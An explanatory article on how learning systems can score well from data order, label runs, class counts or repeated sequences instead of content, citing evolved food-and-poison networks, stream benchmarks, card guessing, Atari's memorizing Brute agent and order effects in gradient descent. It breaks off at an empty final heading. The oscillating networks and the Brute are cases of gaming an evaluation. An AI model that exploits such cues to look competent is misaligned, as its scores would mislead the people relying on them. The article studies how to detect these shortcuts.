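# Learning from data order and batch composition instead of content

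## What does it mean to learn from order or batch composition?

A machine-learning model learns from examples. In the most common setting, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the correct answer for that input, and the goal of training is for the model to predict labels for new inputs. The examples are chosen by some rule and given to the model in some order, usually in small groups. The rule, order and grouping make up the *presentation* of the data. The *content* of an example is the information in its input that bears on its label. When presentation happens to predict the labels, a model can score well by using it while learning little about content, but the score then holds only as long as the data keep arriving in the same way.

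### The food-and-poison experiment

An unusually clean case comes from digital evolution, in which researchers breed programs by copying them, mutating the copies and keeping those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from the field. One of them, "Why Learn When You Can Oscillate?", describes an experiment whose corrected version appears in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015). All three experimenters also co-wrote the collection, so the account is first-hand, but it gives no scores.

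The simulated organism has a small neural network for a brain. It meets food items one at a time and can eat or ignore each one. In the published version, eight input neurons encode which item is present, four for summer items and four for winter ones. Two more fire after the organism eats, one if the item was nutritious and the other if it was poisonous. Every day the organism meets all four items of the season, two of them nutritious and two poisonous. A season lasts five days, and a lifetime lasts three years, each with a summer and a winter, for a total of 120 meetings. An organism scores 0.5 if it eats everything or nothing, and 1.0 if it eats all of the nutritious items and none of the poisonous ones.

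Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to select for learning within a lifetime, so they drew a new set of edible items each generation. If apples had been edible in every generation, selection could have built "eat apples" into the inherited network, and no organism would have needed to learn anything. With the items changing, an organism had to taste an item, register the reward or punishment, and remember which item caused it to do well.

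Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input. (The best networks on the repaired task had a median of 82 connections, or 35.5 when the researchers penalized connections.) Food and poison strictly alternated, so the networks only had to reverse their most recent reward, eating each item unless the last one had brought a reward. Food brings a reward, so the organism skips the next item, which is poison. Skipping brings no reward, so it eats the item after that, which is food. If the sequence opens with poison, the rule makes one mistake and is correct from then on.

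Redrawing the edible items did not prevent this. It removed every lasting link between an item and its value, but the reversal rule uses no such link. Redrawing may even have favored the rule, since alternation held in every generation while edibility kept changing. Oscillating also scored higher than learning. A network that learns has to try unfamiliar items before it can tell which are edible. On the repaired task, even the better of the two groups of networks reached a median score of only 0.94, whereas Lehman and colleagues call the oscillating solutions perfect.

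The researchers fixed the problem in the published design by randomizing the order of each day's four items. Two foods and two poisons can appear in six different orders. Across all six, the reversal rule gives the correct decision in 13 of 24 cases, or 54%, compared with 50% for eating everything.

A list of exploits quoted in the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* mistakenly describes the networks in this story as classifiers of mushroom images. Ellefsen and colleagues' networks had one input neuron per food item and received no images.

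### Batches, epochs and shuffling

Most networks today get their weights from gradient descent rather than evolution, and the order of the data affects those weights too.

Training by gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient of the loss describes how the loss responds to a small change in each of the network's weights. Gradient descent, as Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, explains it, evaluates the gradient at the current weights and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Doing this over the whole dataset for every step is expensive. Practitioners therefore use a *mini-batch*, or batch for short: a small set of examples whose average loss stands in for the average over all of them, the method that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, relies on throughout.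 With weights $w$, step size $\eta$ and batch $B$, one update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_w \, \ell(w; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. A batch of one example makes for a cheap and noisy step. A batch of the whole dataset gives the true gradient at full cost, and everything between is a compromise.

An *epoch* is one pass through the training data. In *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), the program randomly shuffles the training set at the start of each epoch, cuts the shuffled list into consecutive batches, and makes one update per batch. Drawing a new order for each epoch is called *random reshuffling*. The order determines both the sequence of the batches and which examples share a batch, which is called the *batch composition*.

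Shuffling matters because each step uses only its own batch. If a set of cat and dog photographs is sorted by label, every batch in the first half of the epoch contains only cats, and the easiest way to lower the loss is to always answer "cat". When the dogs begin, the easiest way is to switch to "dog". A model that follows the *label stream*, the sequence of correct answers in the order the model sees them, can have a low loss at nearly every step of such an epoch without being able to tell a cat from a dog.

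### Independence and exchangeability

Behind the habit of shuffling stands an assumption from statistics, that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each comes from the same distribution, and none carries information about which others will turn up. A weaker property is often enough. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ as *exchangeable* if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions,

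$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Informally, every order is equally likely. The alternating schedule fails this test badly, since food-poison-food-poison turned up every time and food-food-poison-poison never did. Independent draws from one distribution pass it, and so does a random shuffle of a fixed list.

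Exchangeable examples can still depend on one another, however. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two binary variables where the outcomes 01 and 10 each have probability 3/8, and 00 and 11 each have probability 1/8. The variables are exchangeable because swapping them doesn't change these probabilities. But someone who has seen the first variable can predict the second correctly three times in four by guessing the opposite value.

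The repaired food experiment shows a mild version of the same effect. If the first item is one of the day's two foods, one food and two poisons remain, so the next item is poison with probability 2/3. This is why the reversal rule still does slightly better than a coin flip. The effect nearly vanishes in a long shuffled list. With 1,000 examples, half of them positive, a positive first example lowers the chance that the second is positive from 1/2 to 499/999. Shuffling removes the information in the order, but knowing how many examples of each class there are still helps predict the next one, and in small groups it can help a good deal.

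### A definition

Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the input and label of the example in position $i$, $H_i$ for the history (whatever the model received earlier, past labels and rewards included) and $B_i$ for the other examples in its batch. A model that has learned content predicts from

$$P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A model that exploits presentation predicts from

$$P(y_i \mid H_i, B_i, i),$$

that is, from history, batch-mates or position, with the input left out. The mark of this second kind of success is that it disappears when someone scores the model on the same examples with order and grouping randomized. If the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, then for a predictor that already knows the distribution the extra information is worthless:

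$$P(y_i \mid x_i, H_i, B_i, i) = P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

There is nothing left for a model to exploit.

A learner can legitimately use history, and the food experiment required it, because an organism can only know that this mushroom is poisonous if it remembers eating one. The honest learner combines the past with the present input, looking up what happened with *this* item. If the item were hidden, the honest learner's score would drop to about what guessing earns, while the oscillator's would stay the same. The oscillator is in effect a *blind baseline*, a predictor that never sees the inputs and uses only how they are presented.

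Real models may well learn partly from content and partly from order or batch composition, so reliance on the latter is a matter of degree. A classifier might correctly classify clear photographs from their content but use the sequence of labels for blurred ones. Randomizing the order and batching of the examples would then lower its score, and the size of the drop would measure its reliance on them.

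### Shortcuts, leakage and forgetting

Learning from order or batch composition is related to *shortcut learning*, but the usual account of shortcuts does not quite cover it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned location instead of shape. It did well on new images with the same pattern, but no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the category.

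The location of a star is part of the image, so the cue remains however the images are shuffled, and a random split into training and test data cannot reveal it. The oscillating networks, by contrast, fail when the order changes, even if every item stays the same. A randomly ordered test therefore reveals reliance on a pure order cue but not on a feature of the input, and a test that repeats the training schedule reveals neither.

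*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formalizes the standard view that a correlation between an input feature and the target is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended, and that a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those introduced by sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The alternation of food and poison is most like the signature, because it does not occur in nature and the experimenters introduced it by accident. But an item's position in a sequence is not one of its input features, so someone who searches the inputs for spurious features will not find it.

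*Data leakage* is another related concept. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the independent variables and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. They found papers in 17 fields that documented such errors, affecting 329 studies in all. The definition covers many presentation cues, as well as many errors unrelated to order or batches.

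People most often confuse exploiting order with being affected by it. Order affects nearly all training. The food experiment studied one such effect, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a new task overwrites the connections that stored an old one. Networks that had learned the summer foods were liable to forget them over the winter. Ellefsen and colleagues also evolved networks under a rule that scrambled the learned connections at every change of season. Among networks evolved without a penalty on connections, this raised the median score from 0.78 to 0.91, apparently because what a network kept from one season had been interfering with the next.

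So the sequence of seasons changed how well these networks learned, but it did not indicate which items to eat. The networks still had to judge that from each item's identity. Mixing also has opposite effects on the two phenomena. Mixing old and new tasks during training is a known remedy for forgetting, though Ellefsen and colleagues doubt that it scales, whereas mixing up the order ruins a network that depends on it.

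Training order can even determine whether a network learns a task at all, as *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports for a problem in modular arithmetic. By the definition above, this is also an effect of order on the learning of content, provided that the trained network answers new questions from their inputs, whatever order they come in. The definition therefore relies on randomizing the presentation during scoring, because randomizing it during training would mix up the two cases.

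### Five routes

Information about presentation can reach a model in five ways.

- Internal memory: a network that keeps any state between examples, if only the last reward, can respond to the sequence.
- Weight updates: every training step moves the weights, so the examples just seen tilt the prediction for the next one.
- Layers that mix examples: some layers, batch normalization among them, compute on a whole batch at once, so the output for one example depends on its batch-mates.
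- Traces in the recorded inputs: instruments and subjects drift over time, and if an experimenter records one class after another (a block design), the drift marks the class.
- The prompt: a language model receives worked examples as a single text, where their order and their mix of labels are part of the input.

The last two blur the line between presentation and content, because the order has become part of the model's input. Recorded traces count as randomized only if the order was randomized before recording, because shuffling the files afterwards leaves the drift in each file.

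## How well can a predictor score from past labels alone?

The simplest blind baseline receives only the correct answer after each guess. If the labels are independent draws, those answers don't help, and its best strategy is to always guess the most common class. It can do better when labels come in runs, when the number of each class is fixed in advance, or when the labels come in the same order every time. A model's accuracy is evidence that it has learned any content only if it beats the blind baseline on the same data.

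### Labels that come in runs

When labels persist, the obvious strategy is to repeat the last one. The guess is correct whenever the label stays the same, so the expected accuracy is the probability of that happening,

$$q = P(y_{t+1} = y_t) = \sum_c P(y_t = c)\, P(y_{t+1} = c \mid y_t = c),$$

where the sum runs over the classes $c$. The difficulty of the task doesn't enter into it. If runs last ten examples on average, repeating the last label is correct about 90% of the time, even if no one could tell the classes apart from the inputs. With two classes, rapid switching is just as useful, since the predictor can name the opposite label. The alternating food and poison were the extreme case.

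Data-stream researchers long overlooked the baseline of repeating the last label on the Electricity dataset. Michael Harries published the dataset in 1999. It has 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. Because habits and seasons change, it became a popular test for classifiers that adapt to *concept drift*, a change over time in how inputs relate to labels. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted more than 40 such experiments and showed that repeating the last label scores 85.3%. Always answering "down" scores 58%. If the labels were independent, repeating the last one would score only $0.58^2 + 0.42^2$, or 51%.

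*Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013), a longer paper that Žliobaitė co-wrote, contains the numbers behind the 85%. "Down" follows "down" with probability 0.87 and "up" follows "up" with probability 0.83, so $q = 0.58 \times 0.87 + 0.42 \times 0.83 \approx 0.85$. According to the paper, the label compares the price with its average over the last 24 hours. That would explain much of the persistence, since a price well above that average at noon is usually still above it at half past twelve.

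Of the 16 published accuracies that Bifet and colleagues collected, only six exceeded 85.3%, one of them on a subset of the data, and the lowest was 68.9%. But even a high score doesn't prove that a method adapts well. Žliobaitė showed this by pairing a deliberately useless drift detector with a classifier that ignores the inputs and uses only the labels. After each record, the detector raises a false alarm with probability $\rho$, and every alarm makes the classifier discard its past and start again. Accuracy rises with $\rho$, from 58% at $\rho = 0$, where the classifier never restarts, to 85% at $\rho = 1$, where it keeps only the last label. A detector that fires far too often therefore looks good on this benchmark, because discarding old labels helps the classifier follow recent ones.

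Bifet and colleagues proposed a score with the baseline built in, the Kappa Plus statistic:

$$\kappa^+ = \frac{p_0 - p'_e}{1 - p'_e},$$

where $p_0$ is the classifier's accuracy and $p'_e$ is the accuracy of repeating the last label. A perfect classifier gets 1, the baseline gets 0, and anything worse is negative. The best of the classifiers that Žliobaitė ran on Electricity had an accuracy of 88.6%, which works out at a Kappa Plus of about 0.22.

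Other public streams persist too, though repeating the last label doesn't always pay. Bifet and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Stream | Always the most common class | Repeating the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (prices) | 58% | 85% |
| Airlines (flight delays) | 55% | 58% |
| KDD99 (network intrusions) | 60% | 99% |
| Ozone (ozone levels) | 97% | 94% |

With two classes, repeating the previous label beats always guessing the majority class if the rarer class follows itself more than half the time. Repeating makes two errors for each run of the rarer class, one at the start of the run and one just after it ends, while guessing the majority makes an error on every example in the run. Repeating therefore does better if these runs are longer than two examples on average. In the Ozone data the rarer class follows itself only 11% of the time, so guessing the majority does better.

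Researchers still use the Electricity stream. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate on it that settles around 0.146, and suggests that the model's adaptive learning may explain why the error doesn't jump abruptly. That is an accuracy of about 85.4%, about the same as repeating the last label. *AIBL* (2026) tests online adaptation on the same data in their original order and reveals the true label after each prediction, so a predictor that repeats the last label would have all the information it needs.

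### Recent weight updates as memory

Persistence can be just as strong in image streams with hundreds or thousands of classes. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) examined two streams from *online continual learning*, in which a network trains on data as they arrive. CGLM has 460,000 photographs of landmarks in 10,788 classes and simulates images arriving at Wikimedia Commons. CLOC has 39 million Flickr photographs, and the network must assign each to one of roughly 700 locations. Both streams follow the photographs' real timestamps.

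The usual score on such streams is *online accuracy*, the running average of a network's accuracy when it predicts the labels of each batch before training on it. Hammoud and colleagues' blind classifier predicts the most common of the last $k$ labels, with $k$ tuned to the stream. It scored 50% on the landmarks with $k = 1$ and 17% on the geolocation data with $k = 10$, compared with 0.01% and 2% for a random baseline. A score of 50% with $k = 1$ means that half of the photographs show the same landmark as the one before, probably because people upload several pictures of a place at once.

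The blind classifier keeps past labels in a list. An image network has no such list, so it might not be able to follow the labels in the same way. Hammoud and colleagues tested this with OverAdapt, which uses a ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained on Instagram photographs, with every layer frozen except the last. They update that layer once per incoming batch, always on the newest samples. OverAdapt scored 82% online on the landmarks and 27% on the geolocation data. After training, it scored 5% and 1% on held-out images from the whole stream.

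The memory is in the weights, and a short calculation shows how it gets there. The last layer gives class $c$ the score $s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the image's feature vector, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$. Suppose the network takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, with the usual cross-entropy loss, on an image with features $h$ and label $y$. The score of class $c$ for any other image, with features $h'$, then changes by

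$$\Delta s_c(h') = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[c = y] - p_c\big)\,\big(h \cdot h' + 1\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the label just seen and 0 for every other class. The first bracket is positive for the label just seen and negative for the rest. The features of a ResNet are never negative, so the second bracket is positive for every pair of images. One step therefore tilts the network toward the last label whatever comes next, and most strongly for an image that resembles the last one. Later steps on other labels wear the effect away.

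Hammoud and colleagues' comparison of training rules fits this account. When they trained the whole network on the newest samples, it scored 78% online on the landmarks and retained 7%. When they drew samples uniformly from everything seen so far, it scored 34% online and retained 42%.

OverAdapt must also be getting something from the images, because it beat the blind score on the landmarks by 32 points. It may be recognizing which of a few recent landmarks a photograph shows, which is much easier than picking one out of 10,788. Online accuracy can't separate that skill from simply repeating labels.

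To remove the effect, Hammoud and colleagues proposed *near-future accuracy*. The network trains as before, but the test at step $t$ uses the example at position $t + 1 + S$ instead of the one at $t + 1$. They chose the smallest shift $S$ at which the blind classifier falls to about the random level, because a longer shift would also bring in real changes in the data. That shift was 256 images (four batches) for the landmarks and 16,384 images (128 batches) for the geolocation data. The methods that trained on the newest samples dropped by about 70% on the landmarks and by 20–40% on the geolocation data. Those that sampled uniformly hardly changed and scored higher. With a larger computing budget, a method designed for offline continual learning had the best near-future scores, 38% and 16%. It also retained 77% on the landmarks.

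The shift guarantees only that one particular blind classifier fails. On the Electricity stream, for example, the correlation between labels peaks every 48 records, or 24 hours. A predictor that copies the label from the same time yesterday could therefore still work after a shift that makes one copying the last few labels fail.

### When it is fair to use persistence

Relying on past labels is arguably legitimate, because prices do stay high for hours and a forecaster who ignored that would discard useful information. Bifet and colleagues compare the baseline to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. They also exploit persistence by adding recent true labels to the classifier's inputs, so that it predicts from $(x_t, y_{t-\ell}, \ldots, y_{t-1})$. With a single past label ($\ell = 1$), this produced a positive Kappa Plus on both Electricity and Forest Covertype, a dataset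 of 581,012 patches of land. Two strong stream classifiers had scored below the baseline on Forest Covertype.

The objection is right but incomplete, because a model in use can exploit persistence only if the true labels arrive in time. An electricity trader knows the last half hour's price, but someone has to label photographs, and a person who labels each one as it arrives has little need for a classifier. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the effect of late labels on the CLOC stream. Online accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 15.8% with a delay of ten batches and 11.7% with a delay of 100. They attribute this to training on outdated data, but lost persistence probably accounts for part of it. A hundred batches is 12,800 images, close to the 16,384 at which Hammoud and colleagues found no useful correlation left.

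The runs also have to reflect the order in which things happened, not how someone assembled the file. The patches of forest in Forest Covertype don't occur in sequence, so if neighboring records share a label, that comes from how the file lists them. A classifier that relies on it loses the advantage on a patch picked at random.

Even where labels really do persist and arrive promptly, that persistence supports only some claims. An accuracy of 85% from repeating labels is a good measure of how well one can forecast the next half hour, but not of whether a drift detector works, which researchers were using the benchmark to test.

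### Sets with fixed counts

Shuffling destroys runs but leaves the class counts intact. Someone who knows the counts and sees each answer can track how many examples of each class remain and always guess the class with the most left. Card-guessing research has long studied this problem, partly because parapsychologists tested claims of extrasensory perception with decks of known composition. Diaconis and Graham (1981), in *The Analysis of Sequential Experiments with Feedback to Subjects*, show that this counting strategy is optimal and give a formula for its expected score.

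For two classes, a recursion is enough. Let $h(a, b)$ be the expected number of correct guesses with $a$ examples of one class and $b$ of the other still to come. Then

$$h(a,b) = \frac{\max(a,b)}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,h(a-1,b) + \frac{b}{a+b}\,h(a,b-1),$$

with $h(n,0) = h(0,n) = n$, since the guesser can't go wrong once only one class remains. The first term is the chance of being right now, and the other two average over what is left afterwards. For a set of two and two:

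$$h(1,1) = \tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac32$$

$$h(2,1) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac32 + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 = \tfrac73$$

$$h(2,2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac73 = \tfrac{17}{6} \approx 2.83$$

So counting gets 2.83 out of 4, or 71%, where chance gives 2.

Kuba and Panholzer (2023), in *On Card guessing with two types of cards*, explain where the extra correct guesses come from by tracking the larger of the two remaining counts. While one class is ahead, this count falls by one each time the guesser is right and otherwise stays the same. When the classes are tied, the next card lowers only one of the two equal counts, so the larger count doesn't change. Because the larger count must eventually reach zero, the guesser is certain to get at least as many correct answers as its starting value. Each tie along the way adds a guess with a 1/2 chance of being right. With two cards of each class, the deck starts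 tied and reaches one of each with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3 ties and 5/6 of an extra correct guess.

Diaconis and Graham's general formula follows the same logic for any number of classes. With $c_j$ examples of class $j$,

$$h(c) = \max(c) + \sum_{i} \frac{\prod_j \binom{c_j}{i_j}}{\binom{\sum_j c_j}{\sum_j i_j}} \cdot \frac{\max{}^{*}(i)}{\sum_j i_j}.$$

The sum runs over every nonempty remainder $i$ that the set could pass through, and the first fraction is the probability of passing through it. The term $\max^*(i)$ is the largest remaining count if two or more classes share it, and zero otherwise. For two classes of $k$ examples each, the formula reduces to

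$$h(k,k) = k + \frac12\left(\frac{4^k}{\binom{2k}{k}} - 1\right).$$

Ten and ten gives about 12.34 out of 20, or 62%. (Diaconis and Graham print 12.30, which matches their approximation for large decks.)

The advantage of counting grows only with the square root of $k$, so it is a shrinking share of the total. With 500 examples of each class, counting gets about 519 out of 1,000 right. It hardly helps when the classes are unequal. In a large set split 60 to 40, the expected gain over always naming the bigger class is only about two correct answers. Counting helps most in small balanced sets, such as the test sets common in few-shot learning, where a model has to learn new classes from a handful of examples.

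The relative gain from counting grows with the number of classes. The standard deck for testing extrasensory perception has five symbols with five cards each. Guessing by chance gets 5 cards right on average, and counting gets 8.65. If every class occurs exactly once, the expected score with counting is $1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1n$ (*Extremal expectations in card guessing with partial feedback*, 2026), so with ten classes it is 2.93 instead of 1. For $n$ classes with $m$ examples each, Ottolini and Steinerberger (2022) prove in *Guessing cards with complete feedback* that the score is close to $m + \frac{\pi}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{m \ln n}$ when both numbers are large and $n$ is not enormous compared with $m$.

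Without feedback, every strategy averages 5 correct guesses on the 25-card deck, while a guesser who learns only whether each guess was right can average 6.63. In practice, the feedback may be unintended. *Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (2020) describes a medical trial that assigns 100 patients to four treatments using a deck with 25 cards for each treatment. Staff who have seen the earlier assignments can guess the next one, and may rule a sickly patient ineligible to protect the treatment they favor.

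Diaconis and Graham also worked out how to grade a guesser who has had feedback. In their example, a person guesses 14 of 20 cards correctly from a deck with ten cards of each of two types. A coin flipper would do at least that well 5.8% of the time, so the result looks almost significant. Their *skill score* takes the number of correct guesses and subtracts the probability that each guess would be correct, given what the guesser knew at that point. These probabilities add up to 11.05, which leaves an excess of 2.95, or 1.32 standard deviations. Comparing the 14 with 12.34, the expected score under optimal guessing, would be unfair to someone with real ability who had ignored the card counts.

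### Sequences that repeat

If the label sequence is identical every time, a predictor can memorize it and needs neither runs nor counts. In reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions to earn rewards, the equivalent is memorizing a list of actions. The best-known case is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test such agents. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the original console had no source of randomness, and that almost all the games start in the same state and respond identically to the same actions. An agent could therefore earn a high score by replaying a good list of button presses without looking at the screen.

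The paper demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every history it has visited in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, one visit is enough to learn exactly what an action leads to. An earlier study by Bellemare and colleagues, which used a different protocol, found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

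The remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action instead. An agent that watches the screen can correct for this, but a memorized list soon falls out of step with the game. If the list changes action 20 times, the chance that it plays exactly as written is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The paper compares the Brute with DQN, a standard learning agent that chooses its actions from the screen image, after 50 million frames of play:

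| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Adding sticky actions wiped out most of the Brute's score on those games but barely changed DQN's. Memorizing didn't work on every game, and the Brute did poorly on the other three even without sticky actions. But where it did work, nobody could tell from the score alone that the agent couldn't cope with even a slight disturbance.

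Some researchers had instead varied the start of the game, for instance by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps. This makes a single fixed list of actions less reliable, but everything after the start remains deterministic, so an agent can still exploit a perfectly timed sequence. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions typically lowered the scores of learning agents somewhat but did not change the ranking of the two agents it compared.

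## Can training order teach a network something that no single example contains?

Training on the same examples in a different order produces a different network, because each gradient step starts from the weights that earlier steps left behind. The difference remains after training ends. LeDoux argues that a network can learn information from the order that none of its training examples contains. The effect of order on the weights is well established, but the evidence that it can teach a network such information comes mostly from one experiment on a toy problem.

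### Why gradient steps do not commute

Take two batches, A and B, with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$, and with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the current weights $\theta$. A step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. The gradient on B at the new weights is then

$$\nabla L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx g_B - \eta H_B\, g_A,$$

where $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The correction $-\eta H_B g_A$ comes from neither batch alone, since it combines the curvature of B's loss with the step taken on A. If B comes first, A's gradient changes by $-\eta H_A g_B$ instead. The two orders therefore end at different weights, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) gives the gap as

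$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B) + O(\eta^3).$$

A network with a single weight $\theta$ can show this. Let $L_A = (\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1, and $L_B = 3(\theta+1)^2/2$, which is lowest at −1 and three times as curved. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$.

- A then B: A's gradient is −1, so the weight moves to 0.1. B's gradient there is 3.3, up from 3 at the start, and the weight ends at −0.23.
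- B then A: B's gradient is 3, so the weight moves to −0.3. A's gradient there is −1.3, and the weight ends at −0.17.

The formula gives $0.01 \times (3 \times (-1) - 1 \times 3) = -0.06$, which is exactly the gap because these losses are quadratic. In both orders, the later batch moves the weight further than it would have at the start, because the earlier step moved the weight away from the later batch's minimum.

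With plain gradient descent, the gap shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving $\eta$ cuts it to a quarter. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that with momentum or AdamW, a widely used optimizer, the effect of reordering is generally proportional to $\eta$ itself. Both keep a running average of past gradients, and a gradient that enters the average early influences more of the later steps. Over 16 steps with a typical setting, a gradient's weight in the final result falls from 0.815 for the first batch to 0.100 for the last.

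Training order can affect results enough to mislead researchers. Sweeney fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on two mixtures of mathematics and code that differed only slightly in quality, using 25 shuffles of each. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture would have contradicted the average result 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% of the time at the highest. The order acted as noise here and carried no information about mathematics or code.

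### Random orders cancel, repeated orders add up

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to a whole epoch of $m$ batches. To first order in $\eta$, an epoch ends at the same place whatever the order. The order enters through the second-order term

$$\eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k,$$

which contains one product for each pair of batches, the earlier one supplying the gradient and the later one the Hessian. Reversing the epoch swaps these roles in every pair. Averaging an order with its reverse therefore gives the same result for every order, and the order-specific part cancels.

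Smith and colleagues show that, on average over orders, training still behaves as if the loss had an extra term, $\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_k \|g_k\|^2$, which penalizes large gradients on individual batches. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) had already derived a closely related effect, a push toward weights where a step on one batch also lowers the loss on others. Neither effect depends on which order the shuffle produced.

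The cancellation holds on average but not within any one run. LeDoux compares the order-specific pushes to a random walk. If each epoch has a fresh order, the pushes point in unrelated directions, and after 100 epochs their sum is roughly ten times the size of a single push. If the order repeats, the pushes can keep pointing the same way, and their sum can reach 100 times the size of a single push.

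That growth can't continue forever, because the losses pull the weight back. In the one-weight example, repeating A then B indefinitely brings the weight to −0.62 at the end of each pass. If a coin toss decides the order of each pass, the average settles at −0.54, close to the −0.53 that Smith and colleagues' modified loss predicts. Repeating one order therefore has a limited effect here, but it might matter more in a large network with many good solutions, where a small persistent push could help determine which solution the network reaches.

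### Modular addition in four orders

LeDoux tested this on addition modulo the prime 9973, which works like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 hours. LeDoux used AdamW to train a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute $(a + b) \bmod 9973$ from 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. The training was repeated with the same pairs in four different orders, using the same starting weights and settings each time. LeDoux then tested the network on a million pairs not used in training.

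| Order of the pairs | Test accuracy | Epochs trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stride: by the remainder of $a$ divided by 99, then by $a$, the same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed random: one shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Fresh random: a new shuffle every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, the same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would score 0.01%. With fresh random orders, the network memorized its training pairs but hardly generalized. When the answers were sorted, it didn't learn even those pairs, because each batch contained only eight or nine neighboring answers and the next batch had different ones.

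The most striking result concerns how the network solved the task. One can add modulo 9973 by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. A *frequency* $F$ sets the placement, so that the number $a$ is $Fa/9973$ of a full turn around the circle. Since 9973 is prime, every frequency from 1 to 9972 gives each number its own place, and none suits the task better than another.

Under the stride order, however, the strongest frequency in the network's representation of the numbers was 101 by the third epoch, which is 9973 divided by the stride, 99, and rounded to the nearest whole number. Shorter runs with strides of 50 and 150 gave 199 and 66, as the same rule predicts. The frequency 101 was also strongest for all six random seeds, each with its own starting weights and training pairs. Under the fixed random order, an unrelated frequency, 2205, was strongest at first, but another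 later overtook it.

This may be because the stride order puts numbers that are 99 apart next to one another, and at frequency 101 such numbers sit at almost the same point on the circle. They differ by $101 \times 99 / 9973 \approx 1.003$ turns.

No training example contains the stride, yet someone who inspects the finished weights can recover it. In that narrow sense, the order taught the network something absent from every example. But the network didn't need the stride to add, and the experiment doesn't show that it could use the stride for anything. It answers new pairs from their inputs, not from the order in which they are presented. The training order influenced which solution the network learned and, on this task, apparently whether it learned one at all.

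It is also unclear whether the order of the batches is responsible. Under the stride order, a batch of 256 pairs contains only about eight or nine different values of $a$, mostly 99 apart, so batch composition singles out the same frequency. Both successful orders also repeated the same batches every epoch, while fresh shuffling never did. LeDoux treats batch composition and sequence together and leaves separating them to future work. A simple test would be to keep the batches fixed but shuffle their sequence every epoch. If the network still generalized, the repeated sequence would not be the explanation.

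### How much of the gradient comes from order?

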